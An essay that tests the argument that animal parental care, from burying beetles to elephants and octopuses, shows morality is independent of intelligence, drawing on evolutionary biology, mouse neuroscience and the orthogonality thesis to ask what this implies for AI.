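# Whether morality depends on intelligence, and what animal parental care shows about AI

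## The question and the argument

Many animals, of widely differing intelligence, feed, shelter or defend their young. Some people who think about artificial intelligence (AI) conclude from this that morality does not depend on intelligence, so an AI could become very capable and still lack it. Others take it as a sign that care is simple enough to build into a machine.

In this dispute, parental care means any behaviour by a parent that helps its offspring survive or grow, whatever goes on in the parent's mind. Biologists use the term in much the same way. *What Amphibians Can Teach Us About the Evolution of Parental Care* defines it as everything parents contribute, beyond egg and sperm, that is likely to help offspring survive and grow, and notes that some biologists count bodily inputs as well as behaviour.

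Burying beetles are a good example of parental care in a small animal. Most species breed on the body of a mouse or a small bird. A male and a female usually bury the carcass together, strip off the fur or feathers, shape it into a ball and coat it with secretions that slow its decay (Ratz 2024, *Burying beetles as a model organism to study sex differences*). The hatched larvae rear up and wave their legs at a parent's mouthparts, and the parent regurgitates predigested flesh for them. The parents also defend the carcass against blow flies and against other burying beetles, which might take it over and kill the brood. In the best-studied species, the larvae stay on the carcass for five to seven days and grow about ninetyfold, according to *Evolution of elaborate parental care*. The parents also often kill and eat some of the newly hatched larvae. The usual explanation, according to *From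 facultative to obligatory parental care*, is that a smaller brood best balances the number of larvae that survive against the size they reach.

An African elephant calf spends about 56% of its first two years in close contact with its mother, and a wild calf whose mother dies in that period has almost no chance of surviving, according to *Differences in Mother–Infant Bond and Social Behavior of African Elephant Calves*. Other females also comfort and protect calves that are not their own, as *Elephants as an animal model for self-domestication* notes. When a 5.2-magnitude earthquake shook the San Diego Zoo Safari Park in April 2025, park video showed three older elephants ringing two seven-year-old calves and facing outward for several minutes, according to ABC News' *Elephants at San Diego safari park huddle to protect calves during earthquake*. Elephant defence also draws on experience.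 *Social Disruption Impairs Predatory Threat Assessment in African Elephants* describes an experiment in which researchers played recorded roars to 55 family groups to test whether they could tell three lions from one. The researchers had earlier found that the age of the matriarch, the senior female, plays a key role in such tasks.

The brains behind these two kinds of care are very different. Most insect brains have between 100,000 and a million cells, according to *Arthropod spatial cognition*. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, about three times the human average. Neuron counts are a poor measure of intelligence (97.5% of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which may have more to do with sensing and movement), but the elephant is clearly more intelligent than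 the beetle.

### The argument in six steps

Written out, the argument from parental care to AI goes like this:

1. Animals of very different intelligence protect their young.
2. Protecting the young is moral behaviour.
3. What appears at every level of intelligence is not a function of intelligence.
4. So morality is not a function of intelligence.
5. What holds of animals holds of AI.
6. So capability alone will not make an AI moral.

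Intelligence means the ability to learn, predict and choose effective methods across many tasks. In AI systems it is usually called "capability". Most of the systems now in dispute are language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Training adjusts the numbers inside such a program until its output scores well against examples or some other measure. Fine-tuning is further training of an already capable model to change how it behaves, usually on a smaller and more selective set of material.

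Zoologists can check step 1. Step 2 depends on what counts as moral, which is as much a question for philosophers as for people who study animals. Step 3 is a general principle about evidence, and simple cases make it appealing. For example, earthworms and humans both digest food, so nobody thinks digestion depends on intelligence. Step 5 extends the result from animals shaped by natural selection to machines trained by engineers.

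The argument challenges a common but unspoken assumption, described by Myers and Everett in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, that AI systems will become safer and more moral as they perform better. People who accept step 6 cannot share this assumption, so they cannot expect worries about AI conduct to shrink as the technology improves. Step 6 can also be reached without mentioning animals. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong considers the ways people could design an artificial agent and concludes that we could not presume it was moral from its high intelligence, but would have to find out its goals directly. So step 6 could be true even if the argument from beetles and elephants fails.

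The hopeful reading of the same animals is that protecting the young is moral, or at least the sort of conduct we want from a machine, and that if a beetle can do it, care cannot need much intelligence. Engineers might therefore give care to an AI directly, without waiting for it to emerge from general capability. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, has argued along these lines. According to The Decoder, he wants systems that can only pursue set goals within fixed guardrails, which would include empathy, subservience to humans, and many simple rules such as not running people over. LeCun compares the built-in goals to animal instincts, with parental care as the example. He was responding to Geoffrey Hinton's proposal, reported in Fortune (2025), that AI should have a "maternal instinct" towards people.

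The gloomy and hopeful readings are compatible. The gloomy reading is that capability does not bring care with it, and the hopeful one is that people can supply the care themselves. Together they imply that making a machine care requires building the right motives into it, because making it more intelligent will not be enough.

### Four meanings of "a function of intelligence"

Steps 3 and 4 deny that morality is a function of intelligence. That claim can mean at least four things, and different evidence would count against each.

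The claim that morality depends on intelligence can mean that intelligence is necessary for morality, so that a creature with too little of it cannot be moral. Kant held a view of this kind. He thought that what makes someone a moral agent is rationality, not membership of the human species. Reason in his sense includes standing back from one's motives to ask whether they are good, which is more specific than being good at learning and planning. *Morality and Rationality* points out that someone can think reason is necessary without thinking it is sufficient, and can still give emotions and social norms a large role. One clear case of a moral creature with next to no intelligence would disprove the claim that intelligence is necessary.

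A much bolder claim is that enough intelligence guarantees morality. Morari (2026) defends something close to this in *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, and calls the paperclip maximiser a logical contradiction. The paperclip maximiser is an imagined AI that is brilliantly effective and cares only about making paperclips. A highly intelligent being with bad aims would be a counterexample to the claim. Armstrong names several scientists who behaved in evil ways, among them Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme in the Second World War. A defender of the claim can always reply that human intelligence is not yet enough.

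The best-known denial that intelligence is sufficient for morality is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated in 2012. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps to reach something else. Armstrong observes that an AI that cooperated only as a means to another goal would stop once cooperation no longer served that goal. The thesis concerns which combinations are possible, not which ones people are likely to build, so it is consistent with intelligence and good conduct going together in most real systems.

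The third meaning is that intelligence and morality tend to go together, with exceptions. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, gives the ordinary reason for expecting this. Other things equal, a smarter person reasons better, learns better and knows more, and this should extend to moral reasoning and moral knowledge. A single case can't confirm or refute a tendency, so one would have to compare many people, or many AI systems, and see whether the more intelligent ones behave better on the whole.

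Finally, intelligence may produce morality only together with something else. The obvious candidate is what Charles Darwin called the social instincts, the evolved dispositions to seek company, feel sympathy and help, which include parental affection. The philosopher Mary Midgley, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026), suggested that the sympathies of animals might be the raw material of moral life, which intelligence, and especially speech, must still organise. Darwin held a similar view. If this is right, greater intelligence strengthens morality in a creature that has social instincts, but produces none in a creature that lacks them. To test the claim, one has to hold the instincts steady and see what difference intelligence makes, then hold intelligence steady and see what difference the instincts make.

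### What "moral" means

The word "morality" has two senses, and step 2 can conflate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* defines the descriptive sense as a code of conduct that a society or group puts forward, or that an individual accepts. An anthropologist can record such a code without approving of it. In the normative sense, morality is the code that all rational people would put forward under certain specified conditions. Philosophers dispute the conditions, but anyone who accepts an account of morality in this sense is committed to regarding some behaviour as wrong.

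After the San Diego earthquake, people talked about the elephants in both ways. In Smithsonian magazine's *Watch These Elephants Form an ‘Alert Circle’*, Joshua Plotnik, who studies animal behaviour at Hunter College, explained without moral language how the adults bunch together facing out and push the young into the middle. Mindy Albright, a curator at the park, used normative language when she told the Associated Press it was great to see the elephants "doing the thing we all should be doing".

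This difference matters in practice for AI. A society's code may rank loyalty to the group above avoiding harm to outsiders, and a machine that followed such a code faithfully would have a morality in the descriptive sense but be dangerous to many people. Those who worry about step 6 usually want AI to behave well, not just to follow some moral code.

Philosophers who discuss animals mostly have the descriptive question in mind, and they generally agree that moral behaviour also requires the right kind of psychology. A mindless automaton that shielded a child would not be a moral creature. The literature therefore distinguishes biological altruism from psychological altruism. Biological altruism is behaviour that raises another's reproductive success and lowers one's own, whatever the motive. Psychological altruism is helping out of concern for the other, whatever the reproductive effect.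 A beetle feeding its own larvae is not a biological altruist, because surviving offspring are its reproductive success. An elephant that guards her sister's calf and so raises fewer calves herself would be one. Biologists would explain her behaviour by kin selection, which is natural selection for helping relatives because they are likely to carry the same genes. We cannot tell from either description whether the animal is concerned for the young.

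Acting from a moral motive is also different from being responsible for one's actions. A moral agent can be held responsible, praised and blamed. The philosopher Mark Rowlands introduced the term "moral subject" for a being that sometimes acts for moral reasons, even if it cannot be held responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Duane, a wild chimpanzee who beat a female and threw her from a tree when she would not follow him. She died of her injuries. On Rowlands's account, we can call Duane's motives bad without saying that he deserves blame. An animal or a machine might be a moral subject without being a moral agent.

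### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

Intelligence seems more likely to help someone judge what is right than to make them want to do it. A clever person may quickly see what fairness requires and still have no wish to be fair. Philosophers call someone who sincerely makes moral judgements but is indifferent to them an amoralist, and they disagree about whether such a person is possible. Motivational internalists hold that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. Externalists deny this and, as Bromwich (2013) notes, appeal to everyday examples of people who seem to judge that they ought to do something but are not moved to do it.

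Philosophers also disagree about whether a belief can motivate anyone by itself. One view, which they trace to David Hume, is that it cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example that believing an antibiotic will cure an infection does not lead people to take it unless they also want to be cured or think they ought to treat the infection. If moral beliefs work the same way, an AI could know everything about ethics and have no inclination to act on it. Opponents of Hume hold that a moral belief can motivate on its own or can produce the desire that does. Even internalists, who hold that moral judgments necessarily motivate, claim only that they provide some motivation, which other desires may outweigh.

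The beetle is the opposite case. Whatever makes it feed its larvae, nobody supposes it first works out that feeding them is right.

### Two senses in which an AI might need human values

People also say that an advanced AI will "need" human-like values, which may mean either of two things. One is that the AI could not function well in the world without something like care or ethical understanding. Morari takes this position, holding that ethical cognition belongs to any intelligence that has to operate in physical reality, so a system without it would fail at its own aims.

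The other is that humans need the AI to have such values in order to be safe. That would be true even if the AI could succeed without them. The need would be most pressing in that case, because an AI that could not succeed without decency would either acquire some or stay weak. Armstrong draws a practical lesson of this second kind from the orthogonality thesis. He warns AI designers that high intelligence is not enough to guarantee good goals, so they must work carefully to instil the goals they value.

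For example, a system that designs medicines might find excellent drugs without caring about the patients, and so would not need human values to do its work. The patients, and everyone else it could affect, might still need it to have those values, because the same knowledge of chemistry would work equally well for making poisons.

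## Which animals care for their young

Step 1 of the argument is true, since animals of very different intelligence do protect their young, but most animals don't. Most give their offspring only an egg or a sperm, perhaps some yolk, and a suitable place to start life, according to *What Amphibians Can Teach Us About the Evolution of Parental Care*. Most invertebrates, fish, amphibians and reptiles provide no care after fertilisation, while most birds and mammals provide a lot, according to *Certainty of paternity in two coucal species with divergent sex roles*. Parental care is therefore unusual for an insect such as the burying beetle and fairly ordinary for a mammal such as the elephant.

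### A survey of care

Every mammal mother makes milk, and in over 80% of mammal species she feeds the young without the father's help, as van Schaik, Song and colleagues report in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (2023). In around 90% of bird species, both parents provide for the young. *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates* (Song, Griesser and van Schaik, 2025) counts only four of the more than one thousand bird species in its sample as abandoning their eggs. All four are megapodes, which bury their eggs in warm soil or compost instead of sitting on them.

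The common cuckoo also avoids caring for its young. It lays its eggs in the nests of smaller birds, and although the chick destroys the hosts' own brood, they feed it until it is several times their size. The cuckoo doesn't seem to lack the intelligence to raise young. A female has to find nests, watch the owners and lay at the right moment, which looks at least as hard as carrying caterpillars to a chick.

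Most reptiles leave their eggs, but crocodilian mothers guard the nest. In many species, they also dig out the calling hatchlings and carry them to water in their jaws.

About a quarter of the families of teleosts, the group that includes most living fish, contain species that give care, according to *Parental care compromises feeding in the pumpkinseed (Lepomis gibbosus)*. A family counts even if only one of its species gives care, so this figure does not show how many species do. *Secretion and Function of Pituitary Prolactin in Evolutionary Perspective* reports that about 30% of teleost fish give care. The carer is most often the father. Few fish feed their young after hatching, and care usually means defending the brood and keeping it clean, according to *Brood‐tending males in a biparental fish suffer high paternity losses*. In the cichlid family, every known species gives extended care,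 according to *Repeated Parallel Evolution of Parental Care Strategies within Xenotilapia*.

Only 10–20% of amphibian species look after their young, but they do it in more than 30 ways. Some frogs carry tadpoles on their backs to pools of water and feed them unfertilised eggs. In one species the father keeps the eggs in his vocal sac until small frogs hop out. Some caecilians, which are legless burrowing amphibians, let their young chew off and eat the mother's fatty skin.

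Care is uncommon in insects too, although biologists think it has evolved in more than ten orders, according to *Biparental Care in Insects*. Every earwig species studied so far provides it. *Progressive Provisioning by the Females of the Earwig, Anisolabis maritima* describes how hump earwig mothers guard and clean their eggs, and how the newly hatched young then kill and eat their mothers. There seems to be no good count of how many spiders care for their young. Gilbert and Manica (2015), in *The evolution of parental care in insects*, say only that care by females is widespread among arachnids, which include spiders. A wolf spider, for instance, drags her egg sac with her and then carries the hatchlings on her back.

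### Beetles and an octopus

*From facultative to obligatory parental care* reports an experiment on three species of burying beetle, the insects whose parental care the first section described. The researchers left some broods with their parents after hatching and raised others without them. In *Nicrophorus orbicollis*, larvae survived in all 33 broods with parents but in only one of the 32 without. In *N. vespilloides*, some larvae survived in 30 of the 33 broods without parents, though fewer per brood than with parents. In *N. pustulatus*, more larvae survived without parents, because parents kill some of the brood, but larvae raised with parents were heavier. The three species are closely related and presumably differ very little in intelligence, yet their larvae differ greatly in how much they need care to survive. The researchers attribute this mainly to how well young larvae can feed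 themselves.

Octopuses are much cleverer. They solve problems, find their way around and sometimes use tools. As far as biologists know, nearly all the familiar kinds also guard their eggs. Robison, Seibel and Drazen (2014), in *Deep-Sea Octopus (Graneledone boreopacifica) Conducts the Longest-Known Egg-Brooding Period*, followed one female at a depth of 1,397 metres off California. They found her on a clutch of eggs in May 2007, recognised her by her scars, and returned 18 times over the next four and a half years. Each time she was covering the eggs, and they never saw her eat. She pushed away crabs that came close and ignored pieces of crab they offered with a robot arm. Her skin went slack and her eyes clouded. In October 2011 she was gone. She had guarded the eggs for at least 53 months, and about 160 empty egg cases remained.

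An octopus has brooded its eggs for longer than any other animal on record. But an octopus mother dies around the time her eggs hatch, so her young have to manage alone from the first day, while an elephant calf depends on its mother for years. A young octopus may still grow up to be a good problem-solver, so intelligence doesn't predict which of the two will have a living parent.

### How selection produces care in a simple animal

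Parental care can evolve in animals that don't know what it is for. Natural selection requires only inherited differences in behavior that affect how many of an animal's young survive. Suppose one insect lays 100 eggs and leaves, and two of the young live to breed. Another has an inherited tendency to stay and guard her eggs. Guarding takes energy and time, so she lays only 40, but four of the young live to breed. Her tendency will spread, regardless of what, if anything, she thinks. *Extraordinary siblings* states the general principle that parents evolve to care for their young, even though they have fewer offspring in total, if care leaves more of them alive to reproduce.

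The same reasoning explains why care disappears. Gilbert and Manica compared 2,013 insect species on a family tree assembled from published ones, and concluded that the earliest insects probably did not care for their young. They suggest that insects lost the habit of guarding eggs, which is common among their relatives, when they evolved eggs that resist drying out and an organ for hiding them. Some lineages later evolved care again, typically where conditions were harsh, predators were common or food came in rich patches, such as a dead mouse, which many other animals also want.

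Furness and Capellini (2019), in *The evolution of parental care diversity in amphibians*, did similar work on more than 1,300 species. They found that amphibians have gained and lost simple egg-guarding faster than any other kind of care, while lineages that evolved brooding or live birth have rarely if ever lost them. For both groups, researchers have proposed explanations involving eggs, water, food and predators, and have not needed to assume that the animals became more intelligent first.

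Selection can also favour helping young that are not one's own. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the condition in 1964. As *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* sets out, a gene for helping spreads if *rb* − *c* > 0, where *r* is how closely the helper and recipient are related, *b* is how many more offspring the recipient has because of the help, and *c* is how many fewer the helper has. Relatedness is ½ between parent and child or between full siblings, ¼ between half-siblings, and ⅛ between first cousins.

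Suppose an elephant guards her full sister's calves and, because of the effort, raises one fewer calf of her own over her lifetime. If her sister raises three more calves as a result, then ½ × 3 − 1 = 0.5, and selection favours the guarding. If her sister raises only one more, then ½ × 1 − 1 = −0.5, and selection works against it. If they were half-sisters, even three extra calves would be too few, because ¼ × 3 − 1 = −0.25. Over many generations, elephants whose tendencies happen to fit the rule leave more copies of their genes, even though no elephant does the calculation.

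Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, found that these small birds, which often help to feed other pairs' chicks, lower their own chance of survival by helping. Hamilton's rule doesn't require a particular kind of brain. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* describes an experiment with evolving robots in which the rule accurately predicted when altruism would evolve, even though the robots broke several of the simplifying assumptions that biologists usually make when they apply it. But in its most general form the rule covers every case of natural selection, including those with no relatedness at all, and *The inclusive fitness controversy* acknowledges that there is room for debate about what such an abstract result can tell us about social behaviour.

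### Parents and offspring want different amounts

The calculation is simpler for a parent looking after its own young. A parent is equally related to all its offspring, so relatedness cancels out, and selection favours care whenever it adds more to the present young than it takes from the others. Robert Trivers noticed that the calculation is different for the child. A gene in the child has only an even chance of being in a full brother or sister, so for the child, a loss to a sibling counts half as much as a loss to itself. If *B* is the benefit to the child and *C* the loss to the parent's other offspring, selection favours a parent that gives care when *B* > *C*, and a child that demands it when *B* > *rC*, where *r* is one half for full siblings. *Troubled sleep*, an essay on why babies wake at night, sets out this model.

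In a hypothetical example, a bird is feeding a chick. Each week of feeding wears the parent out, so it will raise 0.10 fewer chicks in future. The first week raises the present chick's chance of survival by 0.50, the second by 0.25, the third by 0.12, the fourth by 0.07 and the fifth by 0.03. The parent does best to stop after three weeks, since a fourth would gain 0.07 and lose 0.10. For the chick, each week's loss counts as only 0.05, so it does best with four weeks of feeding. If its future siblings will have a different father, the loss counts as only 0.025, and the chick does best with five weeks.

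Natural selection limits parental care to what suits all of a parent's offspring taken together, which may not suit the young now in the nest. The octopus is a special case because she will never breed again, so she can devote everything to her current brood.

Few studies have demonstrated conflict between parents and young in nature, and researchers usually don't know whether the outcome is closer to what is best for the parent or for the young, according to *Parent–offspring conflict and its outcome under uni-and biparental care*. The theory predicts that mother rats will start to avoid their pups at weaning, but the title of *Mothers Do Not Show Increased Offspring Avoidance and Elevated Corticosterone Levels* indicates that researchers found no increase in avoidance.

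### Did care make large brains affordable?

Parental care is most common in birds and mammals, whose brains are about ten times as large, for their body size, as those of fish, amphibians and reptiles. The biologists who have worked on this most think the link exists largely because intelligence depends on parental care, rather than because intelligence leads animals to care for their young.

van Schaik and colleagues call the difficulty a bootstrapping problem. Brain tissue uses a great deal of energy, and an animal cannot cut the supply when food is short without risking lasting damage. A young animal has to pay for its brain long before the brain is good enough to help it find food. The larger the adult brain, the worse the shortfall. If parents cover the shortfall, a large brain becomes possible. The growth of young animals fits this story, because across vertebrates the brain grows quickly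 while parents are supplying the energy and slows down when they stop.

Michael Griesser, van Schaik and others tested the idea on 1,176 bird species. *Clever birds need caring parents* (2023), from the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior, describes the work for general readers. Ducks and chickens hatch well developed and soon find their own food. Crows and parrots hatch helpless, and their parents feed them for weeks or months. For each species, the team collected egg size, clutch size and how long parents feed their young, along with diet, climate, group size and other features of adult life. They then tested which of these best predicted brain size relative to body size. Related species resemble each other because they inherited the same traits, so the team used a statistical method that accounts for the family tree.

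Species that lay relatively large eggs, have helpless hatchlings and feed their young for longer had larger brains. The parental measures explained about 50% of the variation in relative brain size, the ecological and social measures about 38%, and all of them together about 57%. Living in large groups, which many researchers had thought important, had little effect, members of the team wrote in The Conversation. *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds* (Hardie and Cooney, 2022) also found a strong effect of how developed the young are at hatching, in 1,886 species. This independent support is useful because most of the other studies come from the same small group of authors.

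Song, Griesser and van Schaik then extended the test to vertebrates in general. Their main analysis compared newborn size with adult brain size in 2,580 species. Among birds of the same adult body mass, species with newborns one standard deviation heavier had brains 0.34 standard deviations heavier, with all masses on a logarithmic scale. The figure was 0.29 for mammals and 0.18 for sharks and their relatives. In ray-finned fish, amphibians, reptiles and lampreys they found no reliable link. Song and colleagues think cold explains much of the difference, because a brain uses a larger share of the energy budget in a cold body and works less well there. In a smaller sample of 1,059 species, newborn size and body temperature each predicted brain size, and each had more effect when the other was high.

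The argument is about what parents do for their young, but much of what these studies measure is parental investment of other kinds, such as a large yolk or a long pregnancy. Song and colleagues left out feeding after birth or hatching because they lacked the data. The bird study comes closer, since it includes the time parents spend feeding their young.

#### Which came first

Szymon Drobniak, a co-author of the bird study, told Jagiellonian University that the birds' way of life changed first and larger brains followed. The team inferred the direction of causation by path analysis, which starts with several diagrams of what might cause what. Each diagram implies that certain traits should be unrelated once certain others are accounted for. For example, if egg size affected brain size only through the length of feeding, then egg size and brain size should be unrelated among species that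 feed their young for the same length of time. Researchers discard the diagrams that fail such checks and rank the rest by how well they fit the data.

The method can only rank the diagrams that researchers draw. In the bird study, most of these showed brain size as an effect, not a cause. The ten that Song and colleagues compared differed on metabolism and temperature, so ranking them tells us little about whether well-provisioned young came before or after large brains. Van Schaik and colleagues themselves expect feedback, in which cleverer parents find more food for their young, who can then grow larger brains, and they say that biologists need new methods to untangle it. It seems fairly certain that parental provisioning and large brains evolved together, at least in birds, mammals and sharks, but much less certain which came first.

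Octopuses, squid and other cephalopods also show that an animal can grow a large brain without a parent to feed it. They have some of the largest brains of any invertebrates, and most live short, solitary lives. In *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) compared 79 cephalopod species. Larger brains were associated with living on the seafloor and in shallower water, where food is richer.

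#### Brain size and intelligence

These results are about brain size, but the argument is about intelligence. Brains also handle the senses and movement, and some fish have large brains because they navigate by electricity. Even among people, brain size explains only a modest part of the differences in intelligence. Most of the studies of parental provisioning use brain size relative to body size, and it isn't clear that this is the right measure. Basava and colleagues cite a comparison of birds and mammals in which scores on self-control tests correlated with absolute brain size but only weakly with relative brain size. The provisioning studies support a link between provisioning and brain size, and a weaker, more indirect link between care and intelligence.

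### Testing step 3

Step 3 was the principle that what appears at every level of intelligence is not a function of intelligence. The same reasoning would imply that heart disease has nothing to do with age, because adults of every age die of it, even though the risk rises steeply as they get older. Finding a trait at both ends of a scale shows that one needn't be at the top to have it, but doesn't show whether it becomes more common, or changes in kind, further up.

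Care is roughly more common in more intelligent animals, since it is rare in frogs and nearly universal in birds and mammals. I would not give this pattern much weight, because care by mammals evolved once, at the base of their family tree, so the thousands of mammal species that show it are closer to one piece of evidence than to thousands. Birds and mammals are also warm-blooded, which may have favored care and large brains separately. Still, the pattern certainly doesn't support the claim that care and intelligence are unrelated.

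The beetles show that care does not require high intelligence. If feeding one's larvae is moral behaviour, as step 2 claims, then morality does not require high intelligence either. This does not establish step 6, which is about whether capability is enough. The relevant evidence for that step is clever animals that don't care for their young, so the cuckoo is a better example than the beetle. But even the cuckoo proves little about morality, because it presumably doesn't know that it harms its hosts. A convincing case would be someone who fully understands what harm is and does it anyway, which we would have to look for among people, or perhaps AI systems.

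Beetles and elephants differ in both instincts and intelligence, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two. An old experiment on octopuses comes closer to changing only the disposition to care. *Cephalopods as Predators* recounts that when the researcher Jerome Wodinsky removed the optic glands of brooding females, they stopped brooding, started to feed again and lived longer than normal. Since they went back to eating, they had presumably not lost their intelligence. Mice can also switch between killing pups and caring for them, with no obvious change in intelligence. These cases are better evidence for the gloomy reading than examples of caring insects, because they show that care can appear or disappear for reasons other than intelligence.

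The opposite comparison, between animals with the same disposition but different amounts of intelligence, is harder to find. *Slowly but Surely* (Song and van Schaik, 2025) compares 18 species of wild primates, all of which care for their young. Species with relatively larger brains lost fewer young before breeding age, and the effect of brain size was nearly twice that of body size. The paper suggests that larger-brained parents protect and feed their young more effectively, but it also discusses another explanation. Young primates often die if they lose their mother, so selection may favour mothers that breed slowly and stay alive, and that alone could make both mothers and young live longer. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured only brains, bodies, ages and deaths, not what the mothers did.

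## What turns parental care on and off in the brain

A male laboratory mouse that has never mated usually attacks newborn pups. Once he has mated and lived with the pregnant female for about three weeks, he carries pups to the nest, grooms them and crouches over them. Because the same animal goes from attacking pups to caring for them, mice are a better test than beetles and elephants of whether care can change while intelligence stays the same.

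Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014), in *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, timed the change from attacking pups to caring for them by giving pups to males at different intervals after mating. Males still attacked at 10 to 12 days. At 17 to 20 days, just before their own pups were due, none attacked and half gave care. By 25 to 27 days, all gave care. The test pups came from another strain, so these fathers were caring for pups that weren't their own. A rough timer may be good enough for a mouse. Killing a rival's pups can make their mother ready to mate again sooner, as Miyamichi (2024) explains in *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice*, but a male who kills pups three weeks after mating may well be killing his own.

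### From a pup's scent to the hypothalamus

Mice have a second scent organ in the nose, the vomeronasal organ, which detects chemicals on contact. Its signals pass through a relay called the accessory olfactory bulb to the medial amygdala, and from there to the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that regulates body temperature and basic drives such as hunger and sex. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) describes the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, as the hub of the network that promotes care.

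The chemicals that provoke attacks are not unique to pups. Kohl (2020), in *Parenting*, reports that they include haemoglobin and a salivary protein that adult females also produce, and that mice need both physical and chemical cues to recognise a pup.

Wu and colleagues bred males without a gene that the vomeronasal organ needs to work. Many of these males retrieved pups, groomed them and built nests, although they had never mated. A virgin male's brain evidently contains the circuits for care, and signals from the vomeronasal organ normally suppress them.

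### The neurons that promote care

Wu and colleagues next looked for the cells responsible. Many neurons in the preoptic area had recently fired in mothers, fathers and virgin females that had looked after pups, but not in virgin males that had attacked pups. Between a third and just under half of the active cells made galanin, a small signalling molecule.

The team then injected a virus that produced a toxin only inside galanin cells, killing an average of about 60% of those in the preoptic area. Three weeks after mating, two of the 14 males that had lost more than half of these cells cared for pups, compared with nine of 12 littermates that had the same injection but lacked the gene that activates the toxin. Most mothers with similar losses failed to retrieve their pups. Virgin females normally care for pups without training, but some with heavy losses attacked them. In males, killing about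 70% of a different group of cells in the same area had no effect on parenting, so damage from the procedure doesn't explain the results.

The reverse experiment used optogenetics, a method that makes chosen neurons fire in response to light. The researchers fitted six virgin males with optical fibres and stimulated the galanin cells whenever a male touched a pup with his snout. The males did not attack in 16 of 18 trials, and often groomed the pup at length. Without the light, the same males attacked in 18 of 19 trials.

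The galanin cells affect different kinds of care in different ways, and they also affect other behavior. Stimulating them in virgin males produced grooming but no other kind of care, and stimulated fathers groomed more but crouched over the pups less. Stimulation also made males move around more and fight other males less, while killing the cells impaired mating. Jamieson and Kohl suggest that the cells may produce an emotional state that makes certain actions more likely, instead of directly triggering each action.

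### The neurons that promote neglect and attack

Other neurons work against care. In *Urocortin-3 neurons in the mouse perifornical area promote infant-directed neglect and aggression*, Autry, Wu and colleagues (2021) found a group of them in another small part of the hypothalamus that make a molecule called urocortin-3. These neurons became active when virgin males attacked pups, but not when mice fought other adults, hunted, ate or were stressed.

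When the team silenced these cells with light in eight virgin males, fewer of them attacked pups, and the effect persisted in a later test without the light. The males still fought adult intruders as much as before. They did not start looking after the pups, so a mouse can lose the urge to kill pups without gaining the urge to care for them.

The researchers used a drug to activate the same cells in virgin females, which then retrieved 18% of the pups, compared with 70% for controls. They investigated pups for as long as the controls did, so they had presumably noticed them. A few attacked pups. Attacks became much more common when the researchers used light to stimulate only the branches that run from these cells to an area next to the amygdala, and 55% of females then bit pups or carried them about roughly. But in a small pilot test, stimulating the urocortin-3 cells in mothers had no effect.

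The opposing systems can also suppress each other directly. Jamieson and Kohl describe cells in the preoptic area that promote care and cells in a neighbouring region that promote attack, and activity in either group inhibits the other. Miyamichi reports that in mothers, the care-promoting cells become easier to excite and the attack-promoting cells harder.

### Did intelligence stay the same?

Wu's and Autry's teams checked behaviors such as movement and fighting, but neither reported a test of intelligence, such as learning or problem-solving. We therefore have to infer that the mice stayed as intelligent as before.

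This inference seems safe for the experiments with light. The same males groomed pups when the light was on and attacked them when it was off, and it is hard to see how a mouse's ability to learn could change from one trial to the next. Older work on rats, which Jamieson and Kohl review, also supports the inference. Damage to the preoptic area stopped female rats from retrieving and grooming pups and building nests, without causing gross problems with movement or perception. Researchers have since found similar effects in mice, marmosets and sheep.

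Natural fatherhood is harder to interpret, because it may change a male's abilities too. Bales, Finnerty-Haggerty and colleagues (2026), in *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals*, cite work that links the growth of new neurons in mouse fathers to recognising their offspring. They also think the brain changes seen in human fathers may affect thinking outside childcare. But recognising his own young better can't explain why a male mouse stops killing pups, because he also spares and grooms pups that aren't his.

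The motivation to care therefore has its own mechanism in the brain. Experimenters can stop a competent animal from caring for pups, or induce some care in one that would otherwise kill them, much as fine-tuning can change an AI's conduct without first making it more capable. This supports the gloomy reading, at least for mice, since a mouse can have all the abilities that care requires and still attack. It also gives the hopeful reading some support, because direct intervention did add caring behaviour, although the light induced only grooming and a pup needs much more than that to survive.

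### Hormones and hunger

Hormones normally do much of what the researchers did with light and drugs. During pregnancy, oestradiol and progesterone make the galanin cells respond more strongly and selectively to pups. Jamieson and Kohl report that when researchers removed the receptors for either hormone from these cells, the usual increase in parental behaviour during pregnancy disappeared. They also report that mouse mothers lacking receptors in the preoptic area for prolactin, a hormone that supports milk production, still made milk but did not care for their pups.

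Oxytocin, known for its role in bonding, seems to matter more for parental care in male mice than in females. Miyamichi describes experiments in which removing the oxytocin gene from one part of the hypothalamus made fathers retrieve fewer pups and spend less time caring for them. Activating the oxytocin cells there made virgin males care for pups instead of killing them. It also made care-promoting cells in the preoptic area more active and the urocortin-3 cells less active. Female mice without oxytocin care for pups almost normally unless food is scarce or they are under severe stress.

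In another rodent, the mandarin vole, oxytocin affects pup killing in both sexes. Some virgin males and females attack pups, while others care for them. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PVN-mPFC OT projections modulate pup-directed pup care or attacking*, found that stimulating oxytocin cells made the attackers slower to attack, and silencing the cells made them quicker. Silencing had no significant effect on voles that already cared for pups. The groups were small, with six to eight animals each, but the results suggest that oxytocin influences whether a vole attacks pups or cares for them, without being needed at every moment of care.

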